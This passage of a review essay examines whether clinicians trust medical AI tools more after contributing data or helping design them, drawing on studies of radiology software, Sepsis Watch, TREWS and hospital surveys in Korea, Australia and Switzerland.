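Announcing that a tool has improved can raise radiologists' trust by more than the improvement justifies. Suppose the old version makes 20 mistakes in 100 cases and radiologists catch half of them, so 10 get through. The new version makes 15. If radiologists check its output less carefully because they heard it had improved, and catch only a third of the mistakes, 10 will still get through and patients will be no better off.

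Radiologists could well relax that much. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced readers often followed wrong suggestions after a run of correct ones. A "learning" label is riskier than a performance report in this respect, because it can increase use without showing people how often the tool is wrong. It can also lead them to expect that the tool's current errors will soon be fixed.

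High expectations can also damage trust later. *The Belief Update Gate* cites an argument that people adjust their trust based on how results compare with their expectations, not just on the results themselves. A radiologist who expects an "improved" tool to be nearly perfect may lose more confidence after its next mistake than one who was told it still gets 15 cases in 100 wrong.

Trust can grow even when users are not promised that a system will steadily improve. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes research in which experts came to trust an AI over time although they recognised its imperfections. Their trust depended partly on the AI's transparency and consistency and on their own values. Frequent updates could make a tool less consistent, since each one may change where it fails.

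A useful notice would therefore report the new version's errors as well as the gain. In the example with stored exams, the department could tell radiologists that, in every 100 cases, the new version gets 7 right that the old one got wrong and 2 wrong that the old one got right. It could also show them some of the newly wrong cases, since a radiologist who knew the old version well has the least reason to expect a mistake there.

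## Tools built with clinicians and tools used in hospitals

Researchers could follow radiologists in a hospital through every step from contributing data to using the tool more, but nobody seems to have done so. The closest examples are two American tools that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians helped to shape both tools and many came to trust them, but they mainly contributed advice on the alerts and the workflow around them, not data. Doctors at a Korean hospital gave fairly high trust ratings to a commercial X-ray tool, although they had contributed nothing to it as far as the published account shows.

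### The missing comparison

Researchers could test the proposal by measuring radiologists' trust before and after they contributed data, or by comparing contributors' trust with that of colleagues who had contributed nothing. One search of PubMed, an index of medical research, and one of the preprint server arXiv found no study of either kind. Such limited searches could have missed a study, especially if it used different terms.

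The closest result concerns BoneXpert, software that estimates the age of a child's bones from an X-ray. *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology* reports a survey in which 32 of 97 users would let the software take over this task completely. The researchers compared this group's reasons for trusting AI with the other users' and found one statistically significant difference. Radiologists whose departments had done their own tests of BoneXpert were more likely to keep reviewing the X-rays themselves.

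Those departments had validated BoneXpert locally rather than contributed data to it, but the result is still a reason to doubt that closer involvement always makes people rely on a tool more. Testing may have shown the radiologists where BoneXpert fails. Alternatively, cautious departments may have been more likely both to test it and to keep checking it, in which case the testing itself may not have changed anyone's views.

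### What radiologists do for AI companies

*Radiologists in the loop* describes how radiologists help build commercial tools. The researchers studied eight companies in Europe, Asia and North America, from an 11-person startup in Lithuania to a US multinational with 50,000 employees. They held 17 interviews, averaging an hour each, with managers and technical staff, and read company documents. They sorted the radiologists' work into nine roles.

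| Stage of development | What radiologists did | Companies (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Suggested clinical problems to solve | 4 |
| Defining the problem | Advised on the company's approach to a problem | 3 |
| Defining the problem | Helped decide what the tool must do | 1 |
| Collecting data | Found and obtained suitable images | 2 |
| Labelling | Labelled images | 3 |
| Labelling | Checked labels made by software or other staff | 2 |
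| Training the model | Judged whether its results made clinical sense | 3 |
| Testing | Tried the tool on varied and difficult cases | 6 |
| Testing | Ran studies and wrote scientific papers | 1 |

Twice as many companies used radiologists to test tools as to label images. Radiologists were often absent when companies designed the screen and decided how the tool would fit into reading a scan.

The paper's introduction states that including radiologists in development can increase trust and acceptance, citing an earlier article. The researchers did not measure trust or acceptance. They interviewed people who made the tools, not radiologists who used them. They also spoke informally to a few radiologists for background, but those radiologists worked for the companies or had ties to them.

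They also list trust among the factors that determine how actively radiologists take part, and report that scepticism about AI's usefulness sometimes held radiologists back. Contributors may therefore trust AI more than their colleagues do before they start contributing.

### A difficult rollout in Brisbane

*Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) studied how a large public hospital in Brisbane, Australia, introduced a commercial tool that marks possible abnormalities on chest CT scans. The team interviewed consultants (senior radiologists), registrars (radiologists in training) and radiographers, with 16 interviews before the launch, nine during the eight-week rollout and 18 afterwards.

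Before the launch, radiologists were cautiously willing to try the tool. One registrar said it would be "almost negligent not to look at it". During the rollout, registrars found that the software produced false positives and more output than they could use. One called its marks "a splatter approach". Another doubted that many people looked at them, because there were so many images and "random tables". A consultant later complained that the software had circled faeces in the bowel.

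The extra output also created work. One consultant held back finished reports for a few hours in case more AI results arrived. Another said radiologists feel obliged, for legal reasons, to comment on anything that appears on screen.

Opinions were more mixed after the rollout. Some people ignored the tool, while others read the scan themselves and then used it as a second check. Naicker and colleagues counted the things people said made the tool harder to adopt (barriers) or easier to adopt (enablers). There were about three barriers for every enabler before the launch, four during the rollout and two and a half afterwards. But only nine people gave interviews in more than one phase, so some of the apparent change may come from interviewing different people.

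Naicker and colleagues do not describe users helping to change the software. Four radiologists had tried it in 2021 and informally reported good experiences. Before the launch, one consultant knew of no way to send feedback, and afterward another said clinicians could have been more involved. Radiologists instead changed how they worked, for example by reporting scans in batches or deliberately ignoring prompts that were rarely useful.

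Involving clinicians more might have helped, but much of that involvement would not have required them to contribute data. Training could have helped the registrar who did not know what the circled images were for. Developers could have cut the number of extra images after talking to a few users. Contributed cases would have been most useful for the false positives, which retraining can sometimes reduce.

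Naicker and colleagues also report that mistrust persisted even after the tool's performance improved, which would be evidence against the idea that improving a tool restores trust. But elsewhere in the paper they report that problems with accuracy, reliability and speed remained unresolved after the rollout. They did not measure the software's accuracy, so users may have kept distrusting it because it was still often wrong.

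### Higher ratings in Korea and Switzerland

Doctors were more positive at a new general hospital in South Korea, which had run commercial AI on every adult chest X-ray since it opened in March 2020. Shin, Lee and colleagues invited all 194 of its doctors to take a survey in July 2021 (*Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, 2023). Of these, 123 responded and 91 finished, including 13 radiologists. On average, the radiologists rated their trust in the AI's results at 66.5 out of 100, and the other doctors rated theirs at 64.9. Because there were only 13 radiologists, the uncertainty range for their average is wide, from about 54 to 79.

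Four months before the survey, the hospital had replaced a version of the AI tool that detected three types of abnormality with one that detected nine. Eleven of the 13 radiologists preferred the new version, as did 83.3% of the other doctors. This is evidence that users notice and welcome an upgrade. The upgrade came from the vendor, and Shin and colleagues don't mention these doctors contributing data to it.

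The survey cannot show whether the upgrade raised trust, because the researchers measured trust only once, after the upgrade. Doctors said they viewed AI more favourably after using it, but they were relying on their memory of their earlier views. They may also have preferred the new version because it covered more conditions, whether or not it was more accurate.

People can use a tool often without being impressed by its accuracy. The radiologists reported consulting the AI for 82.5% of the chest X-rays they read. When Shin and colleagues asked all the doctors why they consulted it, 74.7% chose a lower risk of missing something, and 19.8% chose the relative accuracy of its results.

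An average trust rating also does not show when someone would follow the AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 33 of 65 radiologists said they trusted a brain-bleed detector when it agreed with them, but only two said they trusted it when it disagreed, which is the only time it could correct their mistakes.

Satisfaction can vary widely between tools in the same organisation. In RSNA's conference newspaper in 2025, Antonopoulos described an analysis of nearly 400,000 exams that 20 Swiss imaging centres had processed with AI since January 2021. Across the network, 91% of radiologists had used AI. The researchers gave each type of tool a Net Promoter Score, which is the percentage of users who would warmly recommend a product minus the percentage who are unhappy with it. The score was +86.7 for bone age, +65.2 for X-rays of injuries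 and −55.3 for MRI of the spine.

Sergey Morozov, who presented the work and heads research and development at the network, thought a key factor in deep adoption was that the network had asked radiologists for feedback and acknowledged it. Antonopoulos gives no figures for this. A general policy of listening to radiologists also doesn't easily explain why they liked the bone age tool and disliked the spine tool, unless the network handled feedback on the two very differently. A simpler explanation is that one tool was better or more useful than the other. Late results were also a widespread problem, since only one in five AI results was ready before the radiologist reported the exam.

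The Korean and Brisbane results are hard to compare because the tools, scans and research methods all differed. Korean doctors answered an anonymous questionnaire using a slider, while Brisbane staff talked for about 40 minutes. The Korean software put its results directly after the original X-ray, so doctors could choose whether to scroll down to them. But neither group is known to have contributed data, so data contribution is unlikely to explain why one was so much more positive.

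### Sepsis Watch

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that its users helped to shape. Sepsis Watch estimates which emergency department patients at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina are about to develop sepsis. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watches the results on a tablet and phones the emergency physician about patients who are at high risk or already meet the criteria for sepsis.

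Clinicians proposed the project in 2015 and took part until the launch in November 2018. They decided which measurements would count as signs of sepsis and agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. Designers met the nurses repeatedly to work on the screens. An early version let a nurse hide a patient for 12 hours, but the next one kept every patient visible. After the launch, the team responded to staff feedback by allowing longer comments, showing the treatments doctors had ordered as well as those they had given, and changing which emergency nurse received a call.

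Sendak and colleagues do not report retraining the model on any of this feedback. They had trained it on the records of 42,000 hospital stays, which staff had produced during ordinary care. They left retraining to future work, partly because the tool's alerts affect the data it would be retrained on. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert can look false in the record even though it was useful.

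For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians in the months after the launch. The nurses trusted the model more than the physicians did. Three of the nurses had helped develop the programme, compared with one of the physicians, which fits the idea that involvement builds trust.

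However, the two groups differed in many other ways. The nurses received thorough in-person training and data on the programme's success, whereas the physicians heard about the programme in meetings and emails. The nurses used the tool directly and liked its design. The physicians mainly experienced it as phone calls while they were busy, often about a condition they felt they already recognised well.

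Sandhu and colleagues did not compare the four people who had helped develop Sepsis Watch with the 11 who had not, and four would have been too few for a reliable comparison. They warn that including these four may have made the results more favourable to the tool. They recommend larger surveys that examine whether clinicians' views vary with their involvement in development, which is close to the comparison missing in radiology.

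The nurses said their trust grew as they saw the model correctly predict sepsis. Several physicians wanted to know how well the model was working and to hear about patients whose sepsis they had missed but the model had detected. Learning the outcome of cases mattered to both groups. A hospital can give clinicians this information without asking them to contribute any data.

### TREWS

The other tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), came from Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 13 physicians and seven nurses who used it at a community hospital in the northeastern United States. They based their trust on their own experience with the tool, on studies of it, and on recommendations from colleagues and department heads. They also valued being able to question the developers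 and adjust the screens and the sensitivity of the alerts.

Clinicians' requests changed the timing of alerts as well as the screens. The version at this hospital raised an alert only after there was a sign that an organ was failing. The warnings came later, but doctors had something they could check at the bedside. This probably made the tool easier to trust without making its underlying predictions more accurate.

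TREWS may also have involved a form of data contribution. Henry and colleagues report that its prediction method learns from clinicians' behaviour over time, and that clinicians valued its ability to learn from past interactions. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for the proposal from a working hospital. But the paper does not report how many clinicians mentioned this ability, what the tool learned from them, or whether anyone noticed an improvement as a result. Some clinicians wrongly believed that TREWS only checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, so they are very unlikely to have trusted it because it learned.

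Records of what clinicians did are more impressive than the interviews. TREWS raised 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals, and clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them. With most such systems, either users respond to 6% to 45% of alerts or the hospital needs dedicated staff to handle them. An evaluation could be a dismissal, so the 89% measures how often clinicians attended to alerts, whether or not they agreed with them.

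The tool's accuracy may explain much of that attention. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. At other hospitals, fewer than 20% of the patients flagged by older alerts like the one TREWS replaced had sepsis. All 20 people interviewed preferred TREWS to the old alert, which some found irritating because it kept flagging the same patients. Fewer false alarms give every clinician a reason to pay attention, including those who had no say in the design.

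Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, gives more of the credit to co-design. Mirugwe contrasts TREWS with the widely used Epic Sepsis Model. Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts. Mirugwe concedes that the tools also differ in training data, in what they predict, and in setting and support, but still considers co-design a major reason for TREWS's better results. Mirugwe cites two references for TREWS, but one of them, *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), is about Sepsis Watch.

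### A specialty that corrects AI output

Radiation oncologists, who treat cancer with radiation, would be good people to ask about corrections. They commonly use AI to outline tumours and nearby organs on a scan. *Artificial intelligence research in radiation oncology* (Hoebers, Wee and colleagues, 2024) points out that clinicians can check and amend these outlines. The guide recommends involving clinicians in AI development and suggests that knowing more about AI may increase their trust, but does not test this.

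For *Real‐world implementation patterns and perceptions of artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026) surveyed 80 people, mostly radiation oncologists and medical physicists, through an email list and a conference between July and November 2025. Sixty-eight used AI, and 60 of those used it for outlining. The average trust rating was 3.55 out of 6.

People who trusted AI more also tended to say that it saved them time (a correlation of 0.57), that its purpose was clear (0.54) and that they understood how developers build it (0.51). Sohn and colleagues' own test found no significant difference between these correlations, which are too similar to support the team's conclusion that trust comes from experience of a tool's usefulness rather than from technical understanding. People who used AI did not trust it significantly more than non-users did, although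 there were only 12 non-users.

The team does not report whether respondents had contributed data or helped shape a tool. It also does not report how often people corrected the AI's outlines, which might have shown whether frequent correction goes with higher or lower trust.

### What involvement costs

The link with time saved is awkward for the proposal, because contributing data takes time. Duke's staff spent about 8,000 hours on Sepsis Watch, roughly what four people work in a year, not counting the many students and trainee doctors who helped. Duke Health paid for all of the tool's development, according to *The Human Body is a Black Box*. Much of the staff time went on engineering, training and meetings, so the total is not an estimate of the time needed to contribute data. In the four weeks before the launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between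 the groups that would have to work together.

Small requests also add up. The Korean hospital took an average of 6,849 adult chest X-rays a month. If its radiologists spent five seconds on each one confirming or correcting the AI's result, that would take them a total of nine and a half hours a month. If the AI saved them ten seconds per X-ray, this checking would use up half the time saved.

Paying clinicians may not be enough to get them involved. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a study of 42 radiation oncology professionals, found that radiation oncologists were short of time and that money did little to persuade them to take part. Many thought AI would sideline or replace them, and at first they saw the researchers as its representatives. The researchers spent months helping with the clinicians' AI projects, asking for nothing in return, before the clinicians trusted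 them enough to join the study. *Radiologists in the loop* similarly notes that companies cannot expect much from radiologists who help out on top of a full-time medical job.

### Who ends up contributing

Everyone in that radiation oncology study was a volunteer with moderate to high familiarity with AI. The Sepsis Watch nurses recommended recruiting only colleagues who wanted the role. That is sensible for running a programme, but if a hospital does it, nobody can learn much about the effect of involvement by comparing the chosen nurses with the rest.

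Dropout can also distort the results. Suppose 20 radiologists start labelling cases, and their trust in the tool averages 60 out of 100. The ten who trust it least, whose average is 50, soon stop, leaving ten whose average is 70. If the hospital surveys only its current contributors a year later, trust will appear to have risen by ten points, even though nobody has changed their mind. To avoid this, the hospital would have to survey everyone who started.

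A few willing testers can also mislead a hospital about how other staff will react. The four Brisbane radiologists who tried the CT software in 2021 liked it, but when the whole department had it, many of their colleagues did not. The four may have been keener on AI than the rest, or they may have used the tool under easier conditions.

### Colleagues who did not take part

Most people who use a tool had no part in building it. At Duke, the doctors and nurses who had helped design Sepsis Watch promoted it to their colleagues as a home-grown solution, while the developers stayed in the background. Sendak and colleagues consider these clinicians crucial in building trust before the launch. Radiologists likewise told Chupetlovska and colleagues that they valued their own colleagues' involvement. But at Duke the emergency physicians remained more doubtful than the nurses, even though one of the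 physicians interviewed had worked on the tool and their own medical director had briefed them about it.

If contributing to a tool increases clinicians' trust in it, the hospital also loses that effect when those clinicians leave. In Brisbane, staff turnover was high and many people used the tool only occasionally. If a quarter of a department's radiologists left each year, only about 42% of the original contributors would remain after three years. Their replacements would have to judge the tool by its performance and by what colleagues told them.

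Involvement can also benefit one group and burden another. The Sepsis Watch nurses took pride in their new role, partly because they had helped to design the programme. They had to phone physicians, one of whom described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". After the interviews, the team stopped requiring nurses to call about patients for whom the physician had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment. Six of the seven physicians interviewed had not helped to develop Sepsis Watch, so the team might have missed this problem if it had listened only to people who had.
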